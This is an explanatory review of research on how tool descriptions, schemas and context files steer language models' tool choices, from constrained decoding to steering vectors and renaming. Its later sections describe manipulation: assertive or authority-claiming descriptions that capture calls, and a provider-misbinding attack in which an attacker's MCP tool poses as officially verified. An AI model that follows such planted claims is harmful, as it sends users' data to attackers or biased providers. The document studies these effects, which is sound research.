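# How tool descriptions, schemas and configuration text change what AI models do

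## The descriptions, schemas and configuration files that models read

A large language model only produces text, so it needs a surrounding program to look up a share price or edit a file. The program offers the model tools, which are functions that the program runs when the model writes a request in a fixed format. The model is normally not given the code of these functions, only a name, a description in ordinary language, and a schema (a machine-readable statement of a request's required fields and types, usually in JSON, a plain-text format for structured data). A model that must answer in a set form also gets a schema for its answer, and a model that works on software often gets a file of instructions stored alongside the code. Specification text is the general name for all of this, and it covers any natural-language text that describes an interface to a model.

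Tool descriptions, schemas and configuration files are part of the input from which a model generates its next words, so rewording a description can change which tool the model picks, whether it calls one at all, and what it finally answers. Engineers often treat this text as documentation, which a human programmer can doubt and check against the code. Whether a rewording changes behaviour, whether it improves the results, and whether the model should obey the text are separate questions.

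*Model Context Protocol (MCP) Tool Descriptions Are Smelly!* (Hasan, Li and colleagues, 2026) gives an example from finance. MCP is a widely used standard by which a server offers tools, with their descriptions, to an AI application. In the example, an engineer builds an assistant that answers questions about a portfolio and connects it to a popular MCP server for Yahoo Finance data. The server's `get_historical_stock_prices` tool takes a `period` from a list that runs from one day to the whole history. Its description adds that the caller can use "start and end" instead, but doesn't list either as an argument or give a date format. Requests for last month's prices go well. But when users start asking questions like "What happened around last March?", the model calls the tool with periods that cover several years, which slows responses and raises costs. The team switches to a modified copy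 of the server, whose description lists `start_date` and `end_date` as arguments in the format yyyy-mm-dd, and the model begins to request only the dates it needs.

Hasan and colleagues present this as an illustrative scenario and give no counts of calls before and after the switch. They use it to motivate their survey of real tool descriptions, nearly all of which had some defect. The date arguments in the scenario also need a second look.

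### One request from start to finish

Hasan and colleagues also trace a simpler request through the same server. A user asks for Apple's third-quarter income for 2025.

Before the model is involved, the application has to find out which tools exist. Its client, the part that talks to MCP servers, sends each server a `tools/list` message, and each server replies with its tool definitions. Each definition is the record that the model will receive for one tool, and contains the tool's name, its description and a schema of its arguments. Under the current revision of the standard, described in Model Context Protocol's *Tools* (2026), the reply also includes a hint about how long the client may keep its copy, and a server's list may change over time. This exchange is now very common. The project behind the standard, Model Context Protocol (2026), reported close to half a billion downloads a month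 of its main development kits.

Next comes the assembly of the model's input. The definitions go in together with the user's question and the system prompt, which is the set of instructions that the company or developer running the model places before the conversation. OpenAI, according to OpenAI's *Function calling* guide, inserts the definitions into the system message in a syntax that its models have met in training, and bills them as input like any other text. Anthropic publishes the template that it uses. In Anthropic's *Define tools*, an opening sentence announces that tools are available, formatting instructions follow, then the definitions, and only after those the developer's own system prompt. A description by an outside author can thus end up directly above the instructions of the company that deploys the model, in the same block of text. (What standing that position should give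 it is a question about authority, not about plumbing.)

An application with many tools may load only some of their definitions at first. OpenAI suggests starting a turn with fewer than 20 tools and offers a search tool that loads others when the model needs them.

The model then picks `get_financial_statement` from the list and writes a call with two arguments, `ticker` set to `AAPL` and `financial_type` set to `quarterly_income_statement`. The call is only text, so nothing has happened outside the model yet. The user never typed "quarterly_income_statement". The tool's description mentions the available types of statement, and the model has to translate the user's ordinary question into one of them.

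The client checks the arguments, asks for the user's consent if the action is sensitive, and passes the call to the server in a `tools/call` message. The server runs the function and returns the income statements. The application then sends the model a second request with the result attached, and the model either answers the user or writes another call. Anthropic's *Tool use with Claude* shows this round trip in code. In OpenAI's account of the same loop, the second request also includes the tool definitions. A task with dozens of calls therefore sends the model the same descriptions dozens of times, which is part of why longer descriptions cost more money.

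### What a tool definition contains, and who writes it

Here is a short definition in MCP's format, condensed from an example in Anthropic's documentation:

```json
{
  "name": "get_stock_price",
  "description": "Returns the latest trade price, in US dollars, of a US-listed stock.",
  "inputSchema": {
    "type": "object",
    "properties": {
      "ticker": {
        "type": "string",
        "description": "Exchange symbol, such as AAPL for Apple"
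      }
    },
    "required": ["ticker"]
  }
}
```

The labels `name`, `description` and `inputSchema` come from MCP, and `type`, `properties` and `required` come from JSON Schema, a general standard for describing data. The tool developer chooses the rest: the tool's name and description, the schema key `ticker`, and that key's description. The model has to write the name and the key exactly when it calls the tool, but it only reads the two descriptions. The user wrote none of this. When the tool comes from a third-party server, the application's developer and the company that trained the model didn't write any of it either.

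MCP defines the description as a "human-readable" account of what the tool does, and provides a separate optional title for display to people. In practice, models read the description most often, and developers write it with them in mind. In Google Cloud's *MCP Tools Reference*, the description of a tool that runs database queries includes the sentence "Prefer the execute_sql_readonly tool if possible." This steers the model towards a different tool and adds nothing about what this one does. Hasan and colleagues describe tool descriptions as part specification of the tool's behaviour and part prompt to the model, and this sentence is a clear example of the second part.

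Many developers write an ordinary Python function and let a framework build the JSON definition from it. Model Context Protocol's Python development kit uses the function's name as the tool's name. It takes the schema from the type hints, which are short annotations that mark an argument as text or a whole number, for example, and the description from the docstring, the explanatory text at the start of the function. FastMCP, another framework for building MCP servers, does the same.

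Programmers write docstrings for their colleagues, and a docstring ordinarily has no effect on how its function runs. But once a framework copies docstrings into tool definitions, a programmer who tidies one up is also editing a model's input, perhaps without thinking about it. python-agents' *Tool Calling with Python Functions*, the guide to a small library that works this way, shows how much this text can matter. It compares two docstrings for a function called `process_order`, which takes an order number and an `action`. The arguments and their types are the same in both versions. One docstring reads only "Process an order." The type hints establish only that `action` is text, so a model has to guess whether the function accepts "cancel", "cancelled" or "cancel_order". The other docstring lists the four valid actions and the format of an order number.

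Developers can also write the definition by hand, separately from the function it describes. According to Model Context Protocol's *MCP Python SDK* documentation, the low-level server in version 2 of the kit sends a handwritten schema to clients but does not check calls against it before the developer's code runs. Version 1 did check them. With a handwritten definition, only the developer keeps the text that the model reads consistent with the code that acts on the call.

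### Output schemas and context files

A developer can use a schema to set the form of a model's answer as well as its tool calls. If the answer has to feed into another program, for instance one that sorts customer reviews into a database, the developer can attach a schema to the request and require the answer to fit it. The schema might have a key `sentiment` with the field description "overall tone of the review". The developer can write the schema directly as JSON or, as with tools, define a class in code and let a library convert it. The provider can then enforce the schema by constrained decoding, which rules out, at every step, any next token (a word or piece of a word) that would break the schema. OpenAI's strict mode for tool calls uses the same feature.

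The model writes a schema's keys as part of its answer, while the field descriptions stay in its input. It must write a key such as `sentiment` before the value, and the key then becomes part of the text it continues from. From here on, "output schema" means the schema of the model's own answer. MCP also lets a tool have an `outputSchema`, but this describes the data the tool returns, which according to the standard is unrelated to schema-constrained answers from a model.

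Context files reach the model by a simpler route, with no server and no schema to check them against. A context file is a text file, commonly named AGENTS.md or CLAUDE.md, in a code repository, which holds a project's source code and its history. When a developer starts a coding agent in the repository, the agent's software looks for a file with the name it expects and copies the contents into the model's input, usually before work on the task begins. Large projects may keep further files in subfolders for the code there. The model receives the file's prose along with the developer's next request, whether or not the prose is relevant to it.

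Configuration files tend to contain commands. GitHub's *Python Mcp Server*, a sample set of instructions for coding agents that build MCP servers, names the package manager to use, forbids an import path that version 2 of the Python SDK has dropped, and requires type hints on every parameter because the SDK generates schemas from them. An agent that adds these hints is therefore writing part of a schema that another model will read.

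### What "silently" means

People who write about this subject often say that specification text changes a model's behaviour silently. Here, "silently" means that the program stays the same, no error appears, and the user usually doesn't see the text that caused the change.

MCP distinguishes two kinds of error. A protocol error means the server cannot process the request, for instance because it calls a tool that does not exist. An execution error means the tool ran into a problem, such as a requested flight date that has already passed, and it includes a message the model can use to correct itself. If a model requests five years of share prices to answer a question about one month, neither error occurs, because the call is well formed, the period is valid, and the data are accurate. Constrained decoding would not prevent this, since both "5y" and "1mo" fit the schema. In Hasan and colleagues'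 scenario, the signs were slower answers, rising costs and large payloads in the logs, and the team found the cause only by looking through traces of individual calls.

MCP recommends that applications make clear to users which tools the model has and ask for confirmation before operations. But users can see a tool's name in a list, or approve a call, without reading the description that led the model to make the call. The application's developers may not have read the current description either, because a server's operator can publish a new one at any time, and clients will pick it up the next time they request the list of tools.

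The stock-price example may not have the first feature, an unchanged program. Glama, a directory of MCP servers, lists a tool called *get_historical_stock_prices* whose description contains the same ambiguous remark about start and end. Its schema accepts a ticker, a period and an interval, but no start or end date. If this is the version that Hasan and colleagues had in mind, the model could not have requested a bounded range however well it understood the description. Each period runs up to the present, so even the shortest one that reached back to last March would have returned every trading day since.

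The modified server presumably accepts the two dates, in which case its author changed both what the tool can do and how it is described. Some or perhaps most of the improvement would then come from the new arguments. The wording may also have contributed, since requesting several years when one would do is a poor choice even among the original options. We can't tell from this example how much it contributed.

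Anthropic's documentation offers a cleaner comparison, with a good and a poor definition of the same tool, `get_stock_price`. Both have the same name and the same single required argument. The poor one describes the tool in seven words and leaves `ticker` unexplained. The good one uses five sentences to explain which exchanges count, what the tool returns, when to use it and what it will not provide. Anthropic tells developers that detailed descriptions are by far the most important factor in how well tools perform. However, it offers the pair as guidance and reports no test comparing them. Hasan and colleagues built a router for running such tests, which swaps one description for another at run time without changing the server's code.

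Renaming a parameter has features of both kinds of change. If a developer renames `period` to `lookback_window`, the function can still do exactly what it did before, but the code that receives the call has to accept the new key. It makes sense to count this as a change of wording, since the model gains no new ability, as long as the tool does the same thing with the same values.

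## How wording enters a model's decisions

A language model writes its output one token at a time. At each step it computes a probability for every token in its vocabulary, given all the text so far. The software around it picks a token, adds it to the text and runs the model again. When the model chooses whether to call a tool such as `get_stock_price`, that text includes the tool definitions.

A language model processes a sentence in a tool description by the same steps as a sentence in the system prompt, and both affect the same output probabilities. Unlike a compiler, which drops comments before a program runs, the model has no step that removes descriptions. So the sentence in Google Cloud's tool description that recommends another tool can influence the model's choice just as it could in the system prompt.

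Providers mark parts of the input, for example with special tokens that open the system message or the user's turn. But these markers are tokens too, and a model gives the marked text extra weight only if it learned to do so in training. We can therefore infer from the mechanism that a description can change the output, but not by how much or whether the change is an improvement.

Gong, Han and colleagues (2026), in *How Do Agentic LLMs Decide to Call Tools?*, measured how different parts of the input affect whether a model calls a tool at all. They worked mainly with Qwen3-8B, an open model with 8 billion parameters. It begins its reply with a special marker when it calls a tool, so the probability of that marker as the first token directly measures the decision. Their prompts put three kinds of text before a coding task: instructions about the model's role, the tool's schema, and a template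 for the format of a call. The researchers removed parts of this text and compared neutral requests with requests for analysis, which use verbs like "discuss" instead of "write".

| Text before the request | Chance of a call, neutral request | Chance of a call, request for analysis |
|---|---|---|
| Role, schema and template | 85% | 0.4% |
| Role and schema | under 0.001% | under 0.001% |
| Role and template | 95% | 41% |
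| Template alone | 100% | 99.5% |

Gong and colleagues found that a template showing how to write a call was enough to make the model call a tool almost every time, even when the user only wanted a discussion. Adding the schema to the role and template cut calls on analysis requests from 41% to under 1%. Part of that drop came from the schema's length, since other text of the same length also reduced calls, though by less. The model's decision to call a tool therefore depended heavily on text the user never sees, even when it looked like a response to the user. The researchers removed text and didn't reword it, so their results don't measure the effect of better or worse descriptions.

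### Schema keys under constrained decoding

An output schema can affect the model in a second way. With constrained decoding, the software also changes the probabilities after the model has computed them. Le (2026), in *Schema-Key Wording as an Instruction Channel in Structured Generation under Constrained Decoding*, sets out the calculation. If p(v) is the model's probability for token v, the probability after masking is

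q(v) = p(v) / Z if the schema allows v, and q(v) = 0 if it does not,

where Z is the total probability of all the allowed tokens.

Suppose the schema for the program that sorts customer reviews allows only "positive" or "negative" as the sentiment. For a lukewarm review, the model gives "mixed" a probability of 0.5, "positive" 0.3 and "negative" 0.2. (For simplicity, each word is one token.) The mask removes "mixed", which leaves Z = 0.3 + 0.2 = 0.5. "Positive" rises to 0.3 / 0.5 = 0.6 and "negative" to 0.2 / 0.5 = 0.4. "Positive" is still 1.5 times as likely as "negative", but the database will not show that the model rated "mixed" highest.

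The same formula applies when the schema requires a key. Often it allows only one token at that point, so Z is that token's own probability and q = p / p = 1, however small p is. But the model then computes every token of the value with the key in its context.

Le compares the neutral key `steps` with a key that reads "Solve the problem step by step, showing all reasoning and intermediate steps". The receiving program can treat the two fields as identical, but the model writes one value after a bare noun and the other after an instruction. In one set-up, the prompt showed only the neutral key, so the instruction reached the model only because the decoder forced it to write those words. A field description also influences the value, but only if it is in the input, where it is further from the value than the key is.

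An instructional key might help when the model writes freely but stop helping once the mask also applies to the value. Le derives a condition that guarantees the advantage survives. Taking the key as already written, Le compares the values the model would write without the mask with those it writes under the mask. Each answer gets a score between 0 and 1, and an unmasked answer that breaks the schema scores 0.

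Le measures how much the mask changes the distribution of values with the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence, which is zero when two distributions are identical and grows as they differ more. For a single masked step it equals −ln Z, where Z is the total probability of the allowed tokens before masking. In the review example that is about 0.69, a large change. A divergence of 0.02 would mean that the allowed tokens already had 98% of the probability. The divergence for a whole value is the sum of the expected divergences at each step.

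Pinsker's inequality, a standard result, then implies that the mask can raise or lower a key's average score by at most B = √(D/2), where D is the divergence for that key. If D is 0.02, B is 0.1.

In the worst case, the mask lowers the instructional key's score by its full bound and raises the neutral key's score by its full bound. The instructional key is therefore guaranteed to stay ahead only if its unmasked advantage is greater than the sum of the two bounds. If both divergences are 0.02, that sum is 0.2. For example, if the instructional key scores 0.85 and the neutral key 0.60 without the mask, the masked scores can't come closer than 0.75 and 0.70.

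This condition is sufficient but not necessary, and it is hard to meet. Le suggests that an instructional key helps by making useful reasoning more likely. Suppose the key raises the share of answers with useful reasoning from 50% to 80%, and that those answers are right 90% of the time and the others 60%. Accuracy then rises from 75% to 84%. Most developers would welcome that nine-point gain, but it fails the test even at divergences of 0.02. The gain may still survive the mask, but the inequality can't guarantee it. For long values, the inequality soon can't guarantee any gain. If forbidden tokens hold half a percent of the probability at each of a hundred steps, D is about 0.5 and each bound is about 0.5. The bounds then sum to about 1, which no advantage on a scale from 0 to 1 can exceed.

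The condition also concerns averages over the whole distribution of answers, but Le's main experiments used greedy decoding, which always takes the most likely next token and so gives one answer per question. A small shift in probabilities may leave that answer unchanged, or it may change an early token and everything after it. In these experiments, the instructional key raised accuracy for some models and lowered it for others. The derivation may explain why, but Le did not measure the divergences or the unmasked scores, and nobody has yet tested the explanation on these cases.

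### Reading and steering tool choice inside the model

A model converts input text into output probabilities through hidden states, which are long lists of numbers that each layer updates and passes on. Researchers can record and alter these states in open models.

To locate the decision to call a tool, Gong and colleagues took 300 pairs of prompts that differed in one verb. They recorded the model's hidden state at layer 24 just before the reply and averaged the difference between the prompts that led to a call and those that didn't. Adding this average difference to the hidden state made the model call a tool on every new analysis request, and subtracting it stopped the calls on requests to write code. The effect was weaker in long customer-service conversations with 16 to 43 tools, where subtracting it stopped 37% of calls and adding it produced calls on 70% of the turns that had none.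 Results were similar overall in six other models. On analysis requests, the verb seems to suppress a tendency to call a tool that the surrounding text has already created.

*Beyond the Black Box* (2026) reports that simple classifiers could use the activations of two larger open models to predict, before any tool call, whether a tool was needed and how risky the action would be. It does not establish whether changing those activations would change the calls.

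In *Tool Calling is Linearly Readable and Steerable in Language Models*, Wu, Wang and colleagues (2026) studied which tool the model picks, a question neither earlier study covers. For each tool, they ran two or three example requests through the model, recorded the hidden state at the last token of each prompt, and averaged these states into a "tool vector". To read the model's choice for a new request, they found the tool vector closest to the request's hidden state. To steer the choice, they subtracted the vector of the tool the request needed from the vector of another tool, and added 0.7 times the difference to the hidden state. The prompt had already opened the call, so the model's next words were the tool's name.

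In a test with 15 invented tools, steering made eight models with 4 to 27 billion parameters write the target tool's full name in 56% to 78% of the 210 ordered pairs of tools. Without steering, the models named the target in at most 1% of pairs. In the three models that the researchers studied most closely, random changes of the same size produced the target's name in at most three of the 210 pairs. The researchers counted only whether the name appeared. Most targets didn't suit the request, because the aim was to test whether steering could control the model's choice.

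Some of the choice between tools is in place before the model selects a word. In the middle layers of those three models, steering switched more calls than a direction built only to raise the score of the tool's name. When the researchers removed the parts of the steering direction that raise the scores of tool names, at least 92% of the switches remained in the middle layers, but almost none remained at the last layer. At the last layer, steering does little more than raise the score of one word, and writing the target's first token directly works better.

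The reading result is less secure. A small text encoder given only the user's request identified the right tool about as well as the tool vectors did, so a correct reading may reflect the content of the request and not the model's upcoming choice. Wu and colleagues tested this by shuffling the tool list and examining the requests where the model's answer changed. The request was the same in both orders, so it couldn't account for the change. On Gemma 3 4B, the reading matched the answer given under the same order 172 times and the answer from the other order 75 times. On Qwen 3 4B the count was 76 to 76, and on Llama 3.1 8B it was 92 to 80, too close to pass the test the researchers had set in advance.

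Tool names also limit steering. A single change at the last layer affects only the first token of the name, so it never switched a call from `get_weather` to `get_news`. On lists of real tools with freshly worded requests, success fell to between 31% and 53%. Most tests used single requests. In 20 live airline-booking tasks, using the reading to override the model's choice changed the success rate by between −30 and +5 percentage points across five models, and none of the changes was statistically significant.

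In one control experiment, Wu and colleagues replaced the 15 tool names with labels from `tool_00` to `tool_14` and kept the descriptions and parameters. Without steering, Qwen 3 4B and Llama 3.1 8B still picked the right tool every time, while Gemma 3 4B's accuracy fell from 100% to 80%. The models could evidently use the descriptions and parameters to choose a tool when the names meant nothing.

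Argument keys mattered more. When the researchers supplied the tool's name and let the model write the arguments, between 27% and 70% of calls fitted the schema, depending on the model. When they replaced the argument keys with `p1`, `p2` and so on, between 0% and 30% did. The model has to write these keys itself, and it seems to write them more accurately when the words are familiar.

### Renaming tools to suit the model

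In *Don't Adapt Small Language Models for Tools*, Lee, Song and colleagues (2025) observed that small models often ignore the names on a tool list and call a plausible tool that doesn't exist. They attribute this to naming patterns the models learned in training. Their method, PA-Tool, therefore gives each tool and parameter a name the model might have generated itself.

PA-Tool shows the model a description without the name and asks for a name 32 times, with some randomness. It then counts how many of the other suggestions are spelled nearly the same as each one, and keeps the suggestion with the highest count. `DietTool`, for example, became `diet_insights`. The researchers call this count "peakedness" and borrow it from work on detecting whether a model has seen a text in training. PA-Tool leaves the descriptions unchanged, and software translates the new names back before a call runs.

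On RoTBench, a test with 105 cases, Llama 3.1 8B's correct tool choices rose from 58.1% to 68.6%, or 11 more cases. On MetaTool, a larger test, its calls to non-existent tools fell by 80%. Most other scores of the four small models also rose. The effect on whole tasks was slight. In simulated customer service for a shop, Llama 3.1 8B completed 11.1% of tasks, up from 9.7%.

It is less clear that familiarity is the reason. PA-Tool derives each name from the tool's description, so it often replaces an uninformative name with one that describes what the tool does. `Figlet`, a tool that turns text into ASCII lettering, became `ascii_converter`. Three people with programming experience preferred the new names in about half of their judgements and the old ones in a tenth. Names that two annotators wrote for the same tools did nearly as well as PA-Tool's with Llama 3.1 8B, and did better on two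 of the four MetaTool tasks with Qwen2.5-3B. Lee and colleagues showed that peakedness rises when a model trains repeatedly on a set of tool definitions, which supports it as a sign of familiarity. But clearer names could produce much of the gain by themselves.

Tool names affect how well these models perform. In versions of RoTBench that alter the names but leave the descriptions intact, small spelling changes cut Llama 3.1 8B's score from 58.1% to 37.1%, and meaningless names cut it to 31.9%. Shuffling the real names among the tools, so that most were wrong, cut it only to 48.6%. The same model's score did not fall when Wu and colleagues named the tools `tool_00` to `tool_14`. The tasks probably explain the difference. Wu and colleagues used 15 tools with clearly distinct jobs and a prompt that had already begun the call, while RoTBench requires the model to produce the whole call in a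 set format.

Constrained decoding, which masks out tool names that aren't on the list, targets invented names more directly than renaming the tools does. It raised Qwen2.5-7B's score on RoTBench from 49.5% to 78.1%, while renaming raised it only to 55.2%. For the two Llama models, renaming did as well as the mask or slightly better. But the mask lowered scores on questions that no listed tool could answer. Qwen2.5-3B fell from 83.6% to 60.9% on these questions, although the mask still allowed it to answer "None". Renaming generally helped larger models less, and Llama 3.3 70B gained almost nothing on average.

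Lee and colleagues also compared renaming tools with rewriting their descriptions. They adapted an existing method, EasyTool, so that each model condensed its own tool descriptions to one or two sentences. Neither change was consistently better. When Llama 3.2 3B had to choose between similar tools, it scored 55.0% with the original text, 65.7% with new names and 45.3% with new descriptions. Qwen2.5-3B did better with new descriptions on most tasks.

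The paper calls the two changes complementary, and on RoTBench the combination often gave the best result. But on MetaTool questions that needed more than one tool, the combination did worse than either change alone in all four models. Qwen2.5-3B scored 46.1% with the combination, down from 75.1% with the original text. With the combination, the same model also reached its best score, 93.4%, on questions where no tool was suitable. The new text may have made the model more likely to reject every tool, which would explain both figures. That would improve its answers only when no tool was suitable.

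## Experiments on which of several tools a model picks

Most of the tests so far had one right tool on the list, so a misleading name or description could show up as a wrong answer. Real lists often contain several tools for the same job. In *Which Metadata Matters for LLM Tool Selection in MCP?*, Li, Qiao and Gao (2026) examined the definitions of 367,174 MCP tools and found 169 named `send_email`, with 78 different sets of parameters between them. If any of several tools could send an email, none of the model's picks among them is wrong, and wording affects only how often the model picks each one. This matters to the tools' providers, who compete for the calls, and to users, whose data go to whichever provider the model picks.

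### Two copies of a tool, one with an edited description

Faghih, Wang and colleagues (2025) set up this kind of competition deliberately in *Tool Preferences in Agentic LLMs are Unreliable*. They took cases with one request and one tool that can fulfil it from the Berkeley Function Calling Leaderboard, a public benchmark of whether models write correct tool calls. To each case they added a second tool with an identical interface and changed only its description. They ran every case twice, listing the edited tool second in one run and first in the other. Averaging over both orders cancels the effect of position, so any remaining difference in use has to come from the description.

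A tool's correct usage rate is the share of test cases in which the model calls that tool at least once with correct arguments and never with incorrect ones. The model's correct rate is the share of cases it gets right with either tool. A reply that calls both tools correctly counts towards both tools' usage rates, so their sum can exceed the correct rate.

The researchers had to run both orders because GPT-4.1 favored the tool listed first. When the two tools were identical, it picked the first in 80.2% of cases and the second in 13.6%. If the edited tool had always been listed first, an edit with no effect would have seemed to make the model pick that tool about six times as often as the other.

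Faghih and colleagues tried one type of edit at a time on GPT-4.1 and on Qwen2.5-7B, a small open model. Assertive sentences, which claim that a tool is the most effective or should have priority, had the largest effect. GPT-4.1 used tools with such sentences up to about seven times as often as the originals. Claims of active maintenance also raised use strongly, and mentioning famous names such as OpenAI or Google reliably increased a tool's use. In their wider comparison of models, the researchers describe the effects of these names and of numerical claims, such as user counts, as subtler. They also added usage examples and changed the length, tone and language of descriptions, but none of these is among the main effects they report. Their strongest edit did include extra text, along with confident claims and signs of credibility. With combined edits, the edited tool's usage rate was more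 than 11 times the original's.

GPT-4.1's correct rate hardly changed (81.0% against 78.9%), as expected, because both tools do the same thing and a correct call to either counts as a correct answer. A developer who tests only accuracy would see that difference of about two points, while one provider's share of the calls could go from half to more than nine tenths. The developer would have to count calls per tool to notice the shift.

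The published version of the paper covers 17 models, up from ten in the first preprint. They include open and proprietary models of various sizes and models trained to reason before they answer. The researchers took the most effective edit of each type and tested the edited descriptions against one another. Assertive sentences and combined edits did best overall. Maintenance claims worked especially well on proprietary models, and the larger and reasoning models remained susceptible, much like the others. Testing two edits against each other can rank them for a given model, but it doesn't measure how far either would beat a plain description.

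### The effect of list order

Some other models share GPT-4.1's preference for the first tool. Wang (2026), in *Advertising to Agents*, gave models pairs of listings and required them to call exactly one. When the listings were identical, GPT-5.4-nano and GPT-5.4-mini each picked the first about 86% of the time. In earlier exploratory trials with two neutral listings, other OpenAI models and DeepSeek-V3 also favoured the first slot. Claude Sonnet 4.6 picked the first listing in only 21% of trials. Because the effect varies by model, the first slot isn't always the best one for a provider, and an evaluator can't apply the same correction for position to every model.

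Order matters most when the listings give the model little else to decide by. In GPT-5.4-nano, the gap between the slots was 72 points with identical listings and 47 points when the descriptions were equivalent but worded differently. The gap disappeared when one tool did not cover the region or language the request needed. Li and colleagues also found that when candidates differed only in name, models often chose the first one listed, and Qwen3.7-Plus chose entirely by position in several comparisons.

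*BiasBusters* (2025) also found biased choices among equivalent tools. It proposes filtering the list to the tools that suit the request and then picking one at random. This removes the effects of both order and advertising. It also discards any accurate information in the descriptions about which suitable tool is better, so it works best when the tools are interchangeable.

### Tests on models from 2026

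The models that Faghih and colleagues studied most closely are now old. Wang's main experiment, which fixed its hypotheses and analysis in advance, comes closest to repeating that work on newer models. It tested four kinds of praise, meaning sales language with no checkable claim: superlatives ("A world-class weather forecast tool"), popularity among developers, endorsement by experts, and promises of delighted users. The experiment used neutral filler text to even out the length of the descriptions and ran every trial with the tools in both orders.

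Using all four kinds of praise together raised a tool's share of picks by 44 percentage points in GPT-5.4-nano and 43 in GPT-5.4-mini. Superlatives alone added 31 and 39 points respectively, and claims of popularity added 18 and 16. Promises of delighted users added only about five. The four kinds together also raised the tool's share in three application areas that Wang had held back until the analysis was final, but no single kind did so reliably. Both models are small and come from one company, and for budget reasons the larger, GPT-5.4-mini, was tested in only three of the 11 main areas.

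Wang's exploratory trials covered more companies but used sales copy that was also longer and hinted at extra capabilities. DeepSeek-V3 chose the listing with the sales copy 95% of the time, and Claude Sonnet 4.6 chose it 68% of the time. No single kind of praise had much effect on Claude.

Li and colleagues tested informative text. In August and September 2026 they gave five models requests for five common tasks, such as sending an email or creating a pull request, together with two, three or five tools that could all do the job. In each comparison the tools differed in exactly one respect: server name, tool name, description or schema. To separate the effect of wording from that of position, the researchers fitted a model in which the probability of picking the tool at position i is

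P(i) = exp(βxᵢ + γᵢ) / Σⱼ exp(βxⱼ + γⱼ).

Here xᵢ is 1 if the tool has the wording under test and 0 if it has the alternative, γᵢ is the advantage of position i, and the sum is over all the tools on the list. The wording under test multiplies a tool's odds of being picked over an otherwise identical tool with the alternative wording by e^β, whatever their positions. For GPT-5.4 mini on weather requests, a description that explained more than the tool's basic function had a β of 1.02, which multiplies the odds by 2.8. Naming the argument `location` instead of `input` had a β of 4.44, which multiplies them by about 85.

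This was the general pattern. Fuller descriptions, which explained parameters or return values, clearly raised selection in 21 of 30 combinations of model and request type, and clearly lowered it in none. Schema changes had the largest and most consistent effects, and names had weaker ones that varied between models. (Clear writing attracts calls as well as boasting does; in another competition among equivalent servers, well-written descriptions drew 72% of selections.)

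The schema results suggest that models judge how well a tool fits the request before they call it. In a contest between two email tools, renaming one tool's `to` argument `recipient_id` cut that tool's share of picks to between 1% and 10%, depending on the model. Renaming it `receiver` left the share between 35% and 51%. The word "receiver" did not occur in the requests, so the models weren't simply matching words. They may have taken `recipient_id` to mean an internal identifier, when the user had supplied an email address. This is compatible with the finding in *BiasBusters* that the match between a request and a tool's text influences choice most, if "match" refers to meaning.

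The form of the request also affects which tool a model picks. To create a pull request on GitHub, a tool needs a repository and its owner. All five models preferred a tool with separate `owner` and `repo` arguments to one with a single `repository` argument when the request named the two separately. When the request gave them as one path, the preference weakened in every model and reversed in Qwen3.7-Plus. So there may be no single best schema, even for one model and one task.

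None of these experiments included the strongest models that the leading companies released in the second half of 2026. They show that wording and order affected choices in models released well after GPT-4.1, but they don't show how large the effects are in the newest models.

### Authority claims and the provider misbinding study

*When Tool Names Are Not Identities* (Anbiaee, Dadkhah and Ghorbani, November 2026) reports that authority-enhanced wording alone did not change which tool any of five models selected. This seems at first to contradict Faghih and colleagues.

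One experiment tests provider misbinding, in which a request meant for one provider's tool goes to another provider's. A legitimate server offers a model a tool called `data_fetch_and_store`, which fetches a dataset and stores it at a destination. An attacker's server offers the same model a rival tool, whose name is either the same or unrelated to the task. The rival's description is unrelated, an exact copy, or a version of the original with added claims, such as that the tool is officially verified or approved for enterprise use. Its schema either accepts the arguments the task needs or asks for unrelated ones.

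This gives 2 × 3 × 2 = 12 conditions. In each condition, every model received ten phrasings of the same request, five times each. The table gives the percentage of these 50 trials in which the model picked the attacker's tool. Figures in parentheses are for trials in which it asked for clarification or left the choice of provider open.

| Rival's name, description and schema | Claude Sonnet 5 | DeepSeek V3 | Gemini 2.5 Pro | GPT-5.4 | Qwen3.7 Max |
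|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unrelated name, authority claims, unsuitable schema | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Unrelated name, copied description, suitable schema | 0 | 22 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Unrelated name, authority claims, suitable schema | 0 (22) | 50 | 42 (56) | 4 | 20 |
| Same name, copied description, unsuitable schema | 0 (22) | 0 | 0 (46) | 0 | 0 |
| Same name, authority claims, unsuitable schema | 0 (24) | 56 | 2 (52) | 4 | 18 |
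| Same name, copied description, suitable schema | 6 (94) | 100 | 84 (16) | 100 | 100 |
| Same name, authority claims, suitable schema | 26 (74) | 100 | 70 (30) | 96 | 100 |

"Alone" refers to the top row, where the rival tool had a name from a different field and no arguments for the dataset or its destination. A model that picked it could not have completed the task, whereas in Faghih and colleagues' experiment the edited tool could always do the job. The zeros therefore show that an official-sounding description doesn't make these models pick a plainly unsuitable tool, but such wording may still affect their choice between suitable ones.

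The second and third rows differ only in the authority claims, and the schema is suitable in both. The claims raised the rival's share from 0% to 42% in Gemini 2.5 Pro, from 0% to 20% in Qwen3.7 Max and from 22% to 50% in DeepSeek V3. Claude Sonnet 5 never picked the rival, but it stopped choosing the legitimate tool automatically in 22% of trials. GPT-5.4 picked the rival only twice in 50 trials. The effect is in the same direction as in Faghih and colleagues' results, though the rival still lost in most cases.

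The unrelated name is a likely reason for that. Anbiaee and colleagues kept all of the task's keywords out of it, so the rival had a disadvantage that Faghih and colleagues' edited tools did not. When Anbiaee's team repeated the condition with five different unrelated names, GPT-5.4 picked the rival in 25% of trials on average, but never with one name and in a substantial share of trials with another. Rewording the authority claims made much less difference. Half of the requests also stressed the trusted destination or the intended provider, which may have made the models more careful.

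The last row of the table is even closer to the design of Faghih and colleagues, since the two tools share a name and a suitable schema and differ only in the description. But it is weak evidence about the effect of wording, because three models already picked the attacker's tool every time when its description was an exact copy. Something other than the wording must have caused that preference, perhaps the order of the list or the way the client handles two tools with the same name. Anbiaee and colleagues don't mention varying the order. If they had run both orders, as Faghih and colleagues did, a pure preference for one position would have averaged out to an even split, and any effect of the claims in the description could have been visible.

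Most of these results can be explained if models discard tools that clearly can't do the job and choose among the rest based on wording and order. Li and colleagues tested the discarding step directly with a request to copy a second person on an email. Only one tool's schema had a field for this, and all five models picked that tool even when it was second on the list.

But the discarding is not perfect. In the fifth row of the table, authority claims led DeepSeek V3 to pick a tool with unsuitable arguments in 56% of trials, up from none with the copied description. Numbers can wear down the filter as well. When the attacker's tools had the same or nearly the same name but unrelated descriptions and unsuitable schemas, GPT-5.4 picked one of them in 4% of trials if there was one and in 28% if there were ten. (Attackers can also optimise a description against a particular model, which neither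 study attempted.)

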